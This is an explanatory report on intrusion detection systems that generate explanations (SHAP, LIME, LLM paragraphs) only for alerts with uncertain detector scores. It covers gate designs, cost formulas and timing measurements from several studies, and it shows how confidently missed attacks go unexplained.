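# Explaining Only Uncertain Security Alerts: Savings, Methods and Unexplained Confident Errors

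## What does it mean to explain only the uncertain alerts?

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a network or a computer and flags activity that looks like an attack. Many of these systems now use a detector, a trained machine learning model that takes a description of each event and returns a number without giving reasons. A second program can supply the reasons as a chart or a paragraph of text, but it usually runs far more slowly than the detector. Some designs therefore run it only when the detector's number falls in a middle range that the designers treat as ambiguous. The rule that determines which events get an explanation is called an explanation gate.

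### One event, from packets to closure

*A Multi-Layer Cloud-IDS Pipeline with LLM and Adaptive Q-Learning Calibration* (Ali, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes a network traffic record that makes a good example. In it, two computers exchange two packets, one in each direction, over port 21, which the old file-transfer protocol FTP uses for logins.

Monitoring software often does not analyse packets one by one. It groups those that share addresses, ports and protocol into a single record, a network flow, which saves memory and keeps most of the meaning, as Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues explain in *eX-NIDS* (2025). The entries in the record are the features. Here they include destination port 21, a duration of 2, one packet each way, and a rate of 1,000,000 packets per second. (The rate looks alarming until one does the division: two packets in two microseconds.)

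The detector turns the features into a detector score, usually read as the probability that the event is an attack. If the score is at or above a threshold, the system classifies the event as an attack and raises an alert. Otherwise, it classifies the event as benign and does nothing.

Two mistakes are possible. A missed attack, or false negative, is an attack that the detector classified as benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is a benign event that the detector classified as an attack. The usual threshold of 0.5 treats the two as equally bad, which hardly anyone in security believes. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, set the threshold by cost instead. If an event has probability p of being an attack, silence costs p × C_FN on average, where C_FN is the cost of a missed attack, and an alert costs (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP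 is the cost of a false alarm. The two balance at

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. A central platform collects alerts from many detectors, Tier 1 analysts make a first pass, Tier 2 investigates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for intruders and does forensics. The first decision on any alert is whether to escalate or close it. Software sometimes makes that decision too. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that imitates analysts' actions, closing benign alerts and escalating critical ones. Automatic closure means dismissing an alert as benign without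 a person looking at it.

An attack can be missed at either end of this chain. An analyst or a program may close an alert that deserved escalation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) also counts these closures as false negatives, and it measures how often dismissed alerts really were benign. Someone could still ask for an explanation of a wrongly closed alert, but an attack that scores below the detector's threshold usually raises no alert, so explaining only alerts leaves out some of the errors. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, points out that a policy of explaining every predicted attack can never explain a missed attack, because the detector labelled it benign. A gate based on scores can select a few of these missed attacks for explanation, those that scored just below the threshold.

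### Two kinds of explanation

Feature attribution divides the score among the features. The best-known method, SHAP, borrows Shapley values from game theory, a way of splitting a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives its form as a plain sum:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

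Here φ₀ is a baseline, typically the detector's average score, and each further φ is the amount by which one feature moved the score up or down. For the port-21 flow, an attribution might look like this (the contributions are an invention, to show the form):

| Contribution | Amount |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.27 |
| Packet rate of 1,000,000 per second | +0.19 |
| Destination port 21 | +0.16 |
| Duration of 2 microseconds | +0.05 |
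| All other features together | −0.09 |
| Detector score | 0.58 |

LIME, the other common method, produces a similar list. It makes many slightly altered copies of the event, records the score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores. TreeSHAP is a fast version of SHAP for detectors built from decision trees. For XGBoost, a popular detector of this kind, the sum holds by default in log-odds rather than probabilities, as Tolay notes.

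These lists show what affected the detector's score, not what caused the activity. The +0.16 in the table means that this detector raises its score for traffic to port 21, but it does not establish that anyone was guessing passwords. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about forensic reports, where an attribution can support a conclusion about malicious intent but cannot prove it.

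An LLM explanation is a large language model's written account of an event. For the port-21 flow, Ali and colleagues report this one: "The high packet rate and short flow duration suggest a potential brute-force attack", followed by the remark that FTP commonly uses the port. Readers don't need to know what a Shapley value is to understand it, but what it explains depends on the model's input.

In *ExAI5G*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026) give the language model the detector's verdict, a logical rule that the event matched, and the five most influential features with their attributions. They instruct it to call a feature with a positive attribution "high" or "a key indicator" and one with a negative attribution "low" or "absent", so the resulting text is a feature attribution put into sentences. Houssel and colleagues start with a simpler prompt, in which they supply the flow record, state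 that the detection system flagged it as malicious, and ask why. The language model has no access to the detector's workings, so its paragraph justifies the verdict from the record and general knowledge. In the pipeline of Ali and colleagues, the language model also returns its own verdict (for the port-21 flow, "attack", with a confidence of 0.80). The language model in *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) interprets what the detector found but cannot change it.

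### Confidence, calibration and the uncertain band

Confidence is the probability that the detector assigns to the class it chose. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, it is the larger of the score and one minus the score, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1. For example, a score of 0.03 means "benign" with 97% confidence. The term is sometimes used loosely. Ali and colleagues define confidence as class probability and give the port-21 flow 0.5807, which could mean a score of 0.58 or 0.42. They give another event a confidence of 0.38, which is presumably a raw score, because the more likely of two classes can't have a probability below 0.5.

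The uncertain band is the range of scores that a designer chooses to treat as ambiguous. Tolay uses 0.40 to 0.60, and the port-21 flow falls inside that range on either reading. Chowdhury and Tanvir apply their "high uncertainty" label only to scores from 0.45 to 0.55. Ali and colleagues' baseline system sends every event with a confidence below 0.85 to a language model, which is equivalent to a band from 0.15 to 0.85.

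The centre of the band also matters, because alerts scoring 0.5 are the closest decisions only if the threshold is 0.5. Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates any highly uncertain alert, even if its score is below the threshold. But their cost-based threshold is 0.09, and every score between 0.45 and 0.55 is already above that, so the rule can never change a decision. The closest decisions for such a detector are on alerts that score around 0.09, far outside the band.

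A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often events are attacks, so that nine in ten events with a score of 0.9 are attacks. It can rank events well and still be poorly calibrated, for instance if only six in ten of those events are attacks.

Prevalence is the share of events that are attacks, and in practice it is tiny. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large operations centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. When prevalence is low, most alerts from even a good detector can be false. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of benign events. A million events then contain 100 attacks. The detector flags 99 of them along with 9,999 benign events, so about one alert in a hundred is real.

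A model can also be uncertain because it lacks relevant training data. A middling score does not capture this epistemic uncertainty, which researchers often measure by training several models and checking how far they disagree. A single detector can return 0.02 for a type of traffic that was absent from its training data, and the score does not show that the traffic was unfamiliar.

### Uncertain and wrong are different properties

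A score is available as soon as the event occurs. Whether the verdict was right depends on what actually happened, which may take weeks to emerge or may never be known. Confident and uncertain verdicts can therefore each be right or wrong. The illustrative events below use a threshold of 0.5 and an uncertainty band from 0.40 to 0.60.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | A flood of connection requests hits a web server. Score 0.98, an alert, and a real attack. | An intruder with a stolen password copies files over an ordinary encrypted web connection. Score 0.03, no alert. |
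| **Uncertain** | The port-21 flow, on the assumption that somebody was guessing passwords. Score 0.58, an alert. | A nightly backup job opens dozens of very short connections. Score 0.55, a false alarm. |

If the port-21 flow came from a misconfigured backup script, it would move one cell to the right, but its score would still be 0.58. The top-right cell holds the confident errors, which are wrong classifications with scores outside the uncertain band. These also include false alarms, such as a company's own vulnerability scanner with a score of 0.97, but those at least reach an analyst or a closure program, while the stolen password does not.

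Even a well-calibrated detector can make many confident errors, because calibration only limits how often each score is wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated detector gives a thousand events a score of 0.5 and a million events a score of 0.001 in one day. The thousand contain about 500 errors, whichever way the detector classifies them. The million contain about 1,000 attacks, and the detector misses every one with 99.9% confidence. Each uncertain event is 500 times as likely to be an error, but the confident events contain twice as many errors in total. Real detectors are often less well calibrated, and *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes confident errors as common among language models used as intrusion detectors.

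A gate that explains only events in the band covers just the bottom row of the table. Explanation coverage is the share of a given group, such as missed attacks, that receives an explanation.

### Why designers build the gate anyway

The argument for explaining only uncertain alerts is that computing resources are limited. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) describes a general setting in which a light model must process every observation in under a second. A large language model is two to four orders of magnitude slower and more expensive, so running it on every observation is not feasible. Feature attribution also takes computation, and the amount varies greatly with the type of detector. Tolay therefore treats explanation as a resource to allocate rather than a step that automatically follows every prediction.

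Analysts' time is also scarce. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) reports that teams receive thousands of alerts a day and typically have one to five minutes for each. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest environments near 1,000. At that pace, 1,000 alerts would take between 17 and 83 hours of work every day. 100 alerts would take about two to eight hours, which one analyst could just about manage, so this part of the argument is much stronger for large centres than for typical ones.

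When a system can explain only some alerts, the borderline ones seem the natural choice. A change in score from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the verdict, and a little extra information can settle the matter either way. Chowdhury and Tanvir argue that a system should not dismiss an ambiguous alert over a slight difference in confidence, and that vague alerts deserve more investigation. Calibration supports this intuition. If scores match frequencies, the chance that a verdict is wrong is one minus its confidence, so the least confident verdict is the most likely to be wrong. Explaining the most uncertain alerts is therefore the right policy for a designer who can provide a fixed number of explanations, has a well-calibrated detector, and regards all errors as equally serious.

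Security doesn't meet those conditions, most clearly because some errors do far more harm than others. Wang proposes using the language model in "ambiguous or safety-critical situations" and minimises the number of calls subject to a limit on the probability of missing a critical event. A gate that checks only whether the score is near 0.5 selects ambiguous situations without considering whether they are safety-critical. It therefore risks missing the most damaging errors, which are attacks that the detector confidently classifies as benign. Their scores fall outside the band, so the gate produces no explanation, and there is usually no alert to prompt anyone to ask for one.

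## How are explanation gates built?

A gate can be a single line of code that compares a number from the detector with one or two limits. Designers mostly use a two-sided band, a confidence floor or an alarm-side trigger. Each passes a different set of events to the explainer.

### The rules

The two-sided band is the simplest. With s for the detector score and l and u for the limits, it reads

explain if l ≤ s ≤ u.

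Tolay compares the band from 0.40 to 0.60 with four other policies.

A confidence floor sets a minimum t for the detector's confidence:

explain if max(s, 1 − s) < t.

With two classes, this is a band from 1 − t to t, which is always centred on 0.5. A designer whose alarm threshold is 0.09 can't centre the band on the close decisions, which are near 0.09, but can set l and u to any values.

With more than two classes, the two rules can give different results. Suppose a detector gives an event probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30 for three kinds of attack and 0.02 for benign. The total probability of an attack is 98%, but the detector's confidence is only 0.35, so the floor triggers an explanation.

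An alarm-side trigger has one limit:

explain if a ≥ θ_g.

Here a is an anomaly score, which measures how far an event departs from normal behaviour, and θ_g is the gate's threshold. The gate excludes every event below the threshold but has no upper limit, so the strongest alarms all qualify.

The table below shows how typical settings apply to five scores, with the anomaly score treated as if it were on the same scale as the detector score.

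| Event and score | Band, 0.40 to 0.60 | Floor, 0.85 | Trigger, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with a stolen password, 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Some other event, 0.30 | – | explains | – |
| The port-21 flow, 0.58 | explains | explains | – |
| Some other event, 0.80 | – | explains | explains |
| The company's own vulnerability scanner, 0.97 | – | – | explains |

The band and the floor both skip the scanner, a confident false alarm, and the trigger picks it up. The stolen password gets no explanation under any of the rules. A trigger can reach missed attacks only if its threshold is below the detector's own alarm threshold, and then only those that score between the two. (A designer can also turn the floor round and explain only the confident verdicts.)

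Wang puts many such rules into one formula, which calls the language model when a risk measure R reaches a threshold θ. For an alarm-side trigger, R is the anomaly score. A confidence floor fits the same formula if R is min(s, 1 − s), which peaks at a score of 0.5. Wang compared eight versions of R on simulated wear in aircraft engines. Those built on the anomaly score gave a better trade-off between calls and missed critical events, by roughly a factor of ten on the summary measure. This result may not carry over to intruders, because engine wear is gradual and not deliberately hidden.

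Wang also proves a limit on what a trigger can miss. If the score is a probability that is never off by more than ε, critical events below the threshold θ make up at most θ + ε of all events. This limit is less reassuring when attacks are rare. With a threshold of 0.10, perfect calibration and one attack in 10,000 events, it is 10% of all events, or a thousand times the number of attacks, so a trigger could miss every attack and still stay within the limit.

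### A cloud detector with a language model behind it

The pipeline that processed the port-21 flow uses a confidence floor. Ali and colleagues built the pipeline to protect three layers of a cloud service: network traffic, the logs of individual machines (the host layer), and the hypervisor, the software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer. Each layer has its own XGBoost detector. The network and host data come from public collections, but Ali and colleagues found no labeled public dataset for the hypervisor, so they used synthetic data.

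The first step compares the detector's confidence with the layer's floor. If the confidence is at or above the floor, the event counts as "known" and the detector's verdict stands. Otherwise, the event is "uncertain" and goes to the next step. Confidence here must mean the probability of the chosen class, not the raw attack score, because only about 3% of the hypervisor layer's events were uncertain. At least half of that layer's records are benign, and a floor on raw attack scores would have made nearly all of those uncertain.

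The baseline version applies its floor of 0.85 to every layer. The main version learns a floor for each layer by Q-learning, a method that finds out by trial and error which action pays best in which situation. The ingredients are:

- **State:** the mean and variance of recent confidence values, and the share of recent events that were uncertain.
- **Action:** the choice of a floor from a fixed menu.
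- **Reward:** positive for a confident verdict that is correct, negative for a wrong verdict or an unnecessary call to the language model.

The program keeps a value Q(x, f) for choosing floor f in state x. After each step it makes the update

Q(x, f) ← Q(x, f) + α [r + γ max Q(x′, f′) − Q(x, f)],

where r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the floors f′ on the menu. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. For example, take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and a floor with a current value of 2.0. If it earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best floor is worth 2.5, its value rises to 2.0 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.25 − 2.0) = 2.125.

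After twenty training episodes, the program makes a final run in which it always takes the floor with the highest value, and it keeps the one it picked most often. The results are 0.81 for the network, 0.66 for the host layer and 0.87 for the hypervisor. (Ali and colleagues once give the host floor as 0.61. That is also the language model's threshold on the host layer, so it is probably a slip.)

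Ali and colleagues describe these floors as adaptive, but training produces one constant per layer. A simpler method, testing every candidate floor on labelled events and keeping the best, would probably give similar results. Either method requires labels showing which verdicts were right, so the floors suit live traffic only as far as it resembles the labelled data.

#### Memory, language model and review

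The pipeline first checks an uncertain event against a memory of attacks it has already confirmed. The program turns the event into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and looks for stored attacks with similar embeddings. It considers how close the matches are, how many there are and how reliable they look. If it finds a good match, it labels the event an attack without calling the language model. Since the memory holds only attacks, it can't be used to label an event harmless. The memory also starts out empty, and in the reported run all 1,109 uncertain events went on to the language model.

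The language model returns a label (attack, benign or unsure), a confidence, an attack type and a short explanation. One host-layer entry concerns a single Apache web server log line, which records the server waiting up to five seconds for activity on its connections. According to the explanation, which Ali and colleagues may have paraphrased slightly, the process "repeatedly enters a polling state with extended timeouts", which suggests slow password guessing. The log line records only one such wait, so it does not support "repeatedly". The explanation also includes a recommendation to check the authentication logs, which is good but generic advice that would apply to almost any event.

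An attack label counts if the language model's confidence reaches the threshold for that layer. For each layer, Ali and colleagues chose the threshold that caught the most attacks while keeping at least 80% of attack verdicts correct. The thresholds were 0.69 for the network, 0.61 for the host layer and 0.89 for the hypervisor.

An attack label with too little confidence gets another chance through a fusion rule, which averages the two confidences:

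S = 0.2 × c_detector + 0.8 × c_LLM.

The event becomes an attack if S reaches the same threshold. In the reported run, the fusion rule promoted no events because every attack label had already passed the direct test. The rule can promote an event only if the detector's confidence is above the threshold, because the language model's confidence has already fallen short and an average can't reach the threshold unless at least one of the two numbers does. But events reach this stage only when the detector's confidence is below the floor. On the hypervisor layer, the floor (0.87) is lower than the threshold (0.89), so the rule can never promote an event. On the host layer, the detector's confidence would have to be between 0.61 and 0.66.

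Everything else goes into a review bucket, a file for analysts to inspect. This includes events the language model labelled benign, so the pipeline never closes an uncertain event on the language model's verdict alone.

#### The fixed floor against the learned floors

Ali and colleagues tested both versions on 5,000 events per layer.

| | Network | Host | Hypervisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
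| Uncertain, fixed floor of 0.85 | 195 (3.90%) | 2,335 (46.70%) | 159 (3.18%) | 2,689 |
| Learned floor | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.87 | |
| Uncertain, learned floor | 178 (3.56%) | 749 (14.98%) | 182 (3.64%) | 1,109 |
| Labelled attack by the language model | 175 | 385 | 1 | 561 |
| Labelled benign | 0 | 236 | 0 | 236 |
| Labelled unsure | 3 | 128 | 181 | 312 |
| Sent to the review bucket | 3 | 364 | 181 | 548 |

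The learned floors cut escalated events by 59%, and the whole reduction came from the host layer. The other two layers together escalated six more events than before.

The pipeline makes this saving by accepting the host detector's verdicts at lower confidence. The 1,586 host events that no longer go to the language model have confidences between 0.66 and 0.85. If those confidences were well calibrated, 15% to 34% of the verdicts would be wrong, or roughly 240 to 540 events. It is unclear whether the change reduced accuracy, because Ali and colleagues report detection scores only for the learned version, which had 88.68% accuracy overall and 70.94% on the host layer. The host layer made more errors than it had uncertain events, so many of its mistakes never reached the language model.

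The labels also raise doubts about how much the language model added. It labelled 175 of 178 network events as attacks and 181 of 182 hypervisor events as unsure. A simple rule that labelled every network event "attack" and every hypervisor event "unsure" would have produced almost the same labels without a language model.

### An industrial gate that leaves detection alone

Kampourakis and colleagues use an alarm-side trigger in a detector for industrial plants. Their detector is a digital twin, which here means a set of rules for how the plant should behave. For example, a tank should fill about as fast as the inflow implies, and opening a valve should increase the flow. At each time step the program scores how badly the plant violates each rule and keeps the worst score. It then takes the maximum over a sliding window of 30 steps, S_window(t), and applies two thresholds:

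raise an alarm if S_window(t) ≥ θ,

call the language model if S_window(t) ≥ θ_g.

Kampourakis and colleagues specify that the gate threshold θ_g should be no higher than the alarm threshold θ, so that every alarm qualifies for an explanation and some developing problems qualify early. They set θ_g to 0.6 throughout but calibrate θ separately for each dataset, using only normal data and aiming for a false positive rate of 0.5%. On HAI, a dataset from an industrial control environment, θ is about 0.60, the same as θ_g. On BATADAL, which represents a water distribution system, θ is about 0.25. This puts θ_g well above θ, contrary to the design, so alarms that score between 0.25 and 0.60 get no explanation. A gate based on uncertainty would be more likely to choose these weaker alarms.

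The gate also requires a cooldown of at least 60 steps between calls and caps the number of calls at 20 per data file. The cooldown is needed because a single violation stays in the sliding maximum for about 30 steps and could otherwise cause some 30 nearly identical calls. If an alarm never stops, the program reaches the cap 1,140 steps after its first call, and nothing later in the file gets an explanation, however serious it is.

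Some triggers space out their calls without a cooldown. In the simplest form of Wang's result, the risk signal drops to δ₀ after a call, can rise by at most L per step, and must reach δ to trigger again. Calls are then at least (δ − δ₀)/L steps apart. For example, a signal that drops to 0.2 and rises by at most 0.05 per step needs at least eight steps to reach a threshold of 0.6. The industrial detector doesn't meet the condition that the signal drops after a call, because its sliding maximum stays high.

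The language model, GPT-5-mini, receives a summary of which rules the plant is violating, for how long and in which part of the process. Its explanation must cite the rules by their identifiers. One explanation from an attack on HAI reported "Sustained inconsistency observed between flow measurements and tank level dynamics" and a mismatch in an actuator's state, and suggested a possible attack on process control. An operator can check this explanation against the two rules it cites.

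Kampourakis and colleagues ran the system with and without the language model to confirm that it doesn't affect detection. On HAI, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.309 with the language model and 0.310 without, and the detector caught 65.5% of attacks either way. On BATADAL, the two runs gave identical figures. Because the gate and the alarm share a threshold on HAI, the roughly one third of attacks that the detector misses there also go unexplained, apart from any brief spikes that it discards as too short to count.

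### PROVEX: explanations only after an alert

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) ranks events and explains only the most suspicious. It adds explanations to KAIROS, an existing detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each event links two of them. A neural network predicts the type of each event from the history of the nodes involved, and the size of its error is the event's anomaly score. KAIROS looks for nodes that accumulate large errors within a 15-minute window. It joins suspicious windows that involve the same nodes into one incident and raises an alert if the incident's total score is high enough.

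PROVEX does nothing until there is an alert. For each window in the alert, it selects up to 25 events with the largest errors and adds up the errors for each node. It then explains up to 20 nodes:

explain node n in window w if an alert covers w and n has one of the 20 highest totals in w.

The explanation identifies the links in the graph that contributed most to the anomaly score. In a test on a recorded attack from a US defence research programme, the most important link was a web server starting a command shell. When Dhanuka and Rastogi removed that link from the graph, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared.

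This adds a quota to a trigger, which caps the workload however much suspicious activity a window contains. The alert in the test covered five windows, so the quota allowed at most 125 events and 100 nodes. Of the 118,635 events, 10,833 had errors above the threshold for unusual events. Explaining them all one after another, at the reported three to five seconds each, would have taken 9 to 15 hours.

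The ranking favours the largest errors, so confident false alarms are likely to get an explanation, but activity outside an alert never gets one. An intruder who uses only the computer's usual programs and files may produce small errors throughout and so trigger no alert.

### An explanation only, or a second verdict too

Tolay's band, the industrial gate and PROVEX add an explanation and leave the verdict unchanged. The cloud pipeline also gets a second verdict from the language model, which can replace the detector's. A confident error in that pipeline therefore goes without a second verdict that could have corrected it, as well as an explanation that might have helped someone notice it. For example, the stolen-password event has a confidence of 0.97, which is above every floor in the cloud pipeline. The pipeline would file it as known and benign without searching memory, calling the language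 model or putting the event in the review bucket.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, study second-verdict gates for web requests. A fast model can close a request as benign, raise an alert, or escalate the request to a slow tier, which may be a language model or a person. Nobody examines the requests that it closes. One of their rules starts from a budget b, the share of benign traffic that the slow tier can afford to see:

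escalate if s > q(1 − b),

where q(1 − b) is the score that a share b of known benign requests exceed. With a budget of 5%, a site that receives a million benign requests a day sends 50,000 of them to the slow tier. Kisielewicz and colleagues therefore also test a budget of 0.1%, which would send 1,000.

Another of their rules uses error rates to set both edges of a band. It sets t_low at the score that about 5% of known attacks fall below, and t_high at the score that about 1% of known benign requests exceed. The fast model closes a request that scores below both thresholds, raises an alert if the score is above both, and escalates anything in between. The band therefore lies at the boundary between the two kinds of traffic, which need not be near 0.5. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the fast model closes at most 5% of new attacks on average, if they are statistically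 like the known ones.

A new kind of attack breaks that condition, and the budget rule doesn't protect against it either. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested this with path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a web server into returning files from outside the permitted folders. With a budget of 5%, a detector based on the language model ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of these attacks when its training data included similar ones. When the training data included none, it escalated 55.4% and closed the rest, so even a perfect slow tier could not have caught those.

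A second verdict can also be wrong. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviews every alert and decides whether an analyst should see it. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts where the evidence it saw included an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attack cases disappeared from the analysts' queue. A gate that only explains can't remove an alert, even if the explanation is poor. The cloud pipeline also avoids part of this danger because it sends events labeled benign to the review bucket instead of closing them.

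The second verdict can also come from a person. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system that sends events below a confidence floor to analysts for labelling and adds events above it to a knowledge base without review. Analysts can still see confident false alarms, because everything the detector classifies as an attack appears on their dashboard. An attack that the detector confidently classifies as normal would not appear there and would enter the knowledge base as normal traffic.

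## What does an explanation cost, and how much does a gate save?

How much time a gate saves depends on how long the explanations it skips would have taken to produce. A feature attribution can take less than a millisecond or more than a tenth of a second, even for detectors of almost equal accuracy. A language model takes seconds to write a paragraph.

### Tolay's measurements

Tolay measured the running time of TreeSHAP on CICIoT2023, a public dataset of network traffic from 105 Internet of Things (IoT) devices, with 33 types of attack. The raw data has 46.8 million records with 39 features each, and more than half are exact copies of others. If copies of one record land in both the training data and the test data, a detector can score well by memorizing it. Tolay therefore kept one copy of each record and discarded any set of feature values that appeared under more than one label. This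 left 20.6 million records, though near-copies may remain.

Tolay used two test sets. The natural one has 3.1 million records in the same proportions as the cleaned data, so 95% of them are attacks. Attacks are rare on a working network. The balanced one has 163,513 attacks and the same number of benign records.

The study compares four detectors. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them. The random forest averages 150 such trees, while XGBoost adds up 300 shallower ones, each correcting the errors of those before it. Logistic regression flagged 31% of benign records as attacks, so only the tree-based detectors are serious candidates. The table gives their results on the balanced test, along with the time each took to score and explain 5,000 events on an ordinary Windows computer with a ten-core Intel processor.

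| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign records flagged | Time to score | Time to explain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.2% | 0.97% | 0.0004 s | 5.64 s | 13,026 |
| Random forest | 96.9% | 0.23% | 0.025 s | 700.8 s | 28,217 |
| XGBoost | 97.2% | 0.46% | 0.004 s | 1.47 s | 358 |

The random forest took 476 times as long to explain as XGBoost, and much of the gap comes from how the two detectors are built. TreeSHAP goes through every tree, and its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The forest has 150 trees of up to 20 levels, while XGBoost has twice as many trees but only up to eight levels in each. The forest also took 124 times as long to explain as the single decision tree, which has the same maximum depth.

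At these rates, explaining a million events would take about 39 hours for the random forest, 19 minutes for the decision tree and 5 minutes for XGBoost. Each explanation time for 5,000 events comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but measurement error could not plausibly explain a gap as large as the random forest's. Tolay did not test the models on a small IoT gateway, where all three would probably be slower.

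### Why the ratio misleads

The last column of the table divides explanation time by prediction time, so a model that predicts quickly can have a high ratio even if its explanations are fast. The decision tree's ratio is large because it scores all 5,000 events in under half a millisecond. The ratio is 36 times XGBoost's and about half the random forest's, but the tree's explanations take less than four times as long as XGBoost's and are 124 times faster than the forest's.

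The ratio also changes with the number of events in a batch. The forest takes 14 milliseconds to score one event and 25 to score 5,000, because most of that time is fixed overhead. Each explanation for the forest takes between 0.126 and 0.140 seconds whatever the batch size, so the ratio climbs from 9 for a single event to 28,217 for a batch of 5,000. Seconds per explanation is therefore a more useful number for planning.

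### A formula for the saving

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a formula for the cost of a gate relative to explaining everything. Suppose there are N events. The gate needs m evaluations of the model to estimate the uncertainty of each event, and an explanation needs d evaluations. If the gate leaves a share v of the events unexplained, then

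cost with the gate = N × m + N × (1 − v) × d,

cost of explaining everything = N × d.

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative cost:

q = m/d + (1 − v).

The gate saves work only if q is below 1, which means that v must be greater than m/d.

Mikriukov and colleagues estimate a neural network's uncertainty by running it 50 times with different parts randomly switched off and checking how much the outputs vary. Their LIME explanations use 5,000 altered copies of each event. With m = 50 and d = 5,000, the first term is 0.01. A gate that explains 10% of events then needs 11% as many model runs as explaining every event, a saving of 89%. If it explains only 1%, it needs 2% as many runs, and half of those are used to decide which events to explain.

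The gate can use more computation than it saves when explanations are quick to compute. Hleha and Hol (2025), in *XAI Optimization for Low-Latency Neural-Based Intrusion Detection Systems in Network Environments*, warn that SHAP can take seconds per event on complex models, and they recommend gradient methods, which trace a neural network's output back to its inputs. In experiments by Mikriukov and colleagues, one of these methods, SmoothGrad, averages the results for 20 noisy copies of the event. With m = 50 and d = 20, the first term alone is 2.5, so the gate takes more computation than explaining everything. A gradient takes longer to compute than a plain prediction, but even if it took three times as long, the gate would have to skip 83% of events to break even.

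TreeSHAP fits the formula less well because it computes the contributions directly from the trees instead of running the model repeatedly. One can still express its computation as a number of predictions by using Tolay's ratio for d. In a random forest, the disagreement among the trees in each prediction also provides an uncertainty estimate, so m is 1. If the gate explains 10% of events one at a time, d is about 9 and q is 1/9 + 0.10, or 0.21. In batches of 5,000, q is almost exactly 0.10.

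Those two results differ mostly because of which computations are counted. The first term now stands for the detector's own prediction, which the system has to make with or without a gate. A gate that uses the detector's existing score adds almost no time, so skipping 90% of explanations saves 90% of the explanation time.

The formula assumes that d is the same with and without the gate, but batching can change it. For XGBoost, Tolay measured 3.3 milliseconds for an event explained alone and 0.29 milliseconds per event in a batch of 5,000. A gate that explains events one at a time as they arrive takes 3.3 milliseconds for each. Once it explains more than about 9% of events, it uses more time than explaining every event in large batches.

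### Faster and slower explanations

Unlike SHAP, logic-based attribution looks for a set of feature values that guarantees the detector's verdict whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) timed one such method, VoTE-XAI, against SHAP on three datasets of attacks on 5G mobile networks. They explained 3,600 alerts from an XGBoost detector, all of them correctly detected attacks.

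SHAP took 0.030 to 0.034 seconds per alert on average, and VoTE-XAI took 0.001 to 0.002 seconds to find one explanation. An alert can have hundreds of explanations, and finding all of them took half a second to nine seconds per alert on two of the datasets. On the third dataset, which has 478 features, it took about 17 hours for each type of attack. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that the full set may suit forensic work, which doesn't need immediate answers.

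Their SHAP times are about ten times Tolay's for single events, although both studies used TreeSHAP on an XGBoost detector. The datasets, model settings and computers all differ, so neither study's figures show how long TreeSHAP takes on XGBoost in general. Timing a few hundred events on the actual system would be more informative for a designer.

Language models are slower still. Houssel and colleagues measured an average of 4 seconds per explanation with a basic prompt on a local Llama 3 model, and 6 seconds when they added background information about the addresses and protocols. They name the version with 70 billion parameters, which would take up 35 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, but they list a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The times may therefore come from a smaller, faster version.

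They also estimated that using GPT-4 over the internet would cost $5.75 per thousand explanations with the basic prompt and $10.37 with the longer one. The second figure seems to use the basic prompt's output length. With the longer prompt's reported output length of 562 tokens, the units in which language models process text, the cost is $11.39. Prices have since changed, but the same calculation applies.

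Calls to outside services can be slow even when the answer is short. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) timed two commercial models that return a verdict without a written explanation. The median call took 0.21 seconds for one and 0.76 seconds for the other. For the slower service, one call in twenty took more than 20 seconds, which Santillana attributes to the service starting up. Sending alerts to a cloud model also raises problems of privacy and of where data may legally be stored, as *Information-Dense Reasoning* points out.

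| Type of explanation | Time per event | Time for a million events |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP on XGBoost, in batches (Tolay) | 0.3 ms | 5 minutes |
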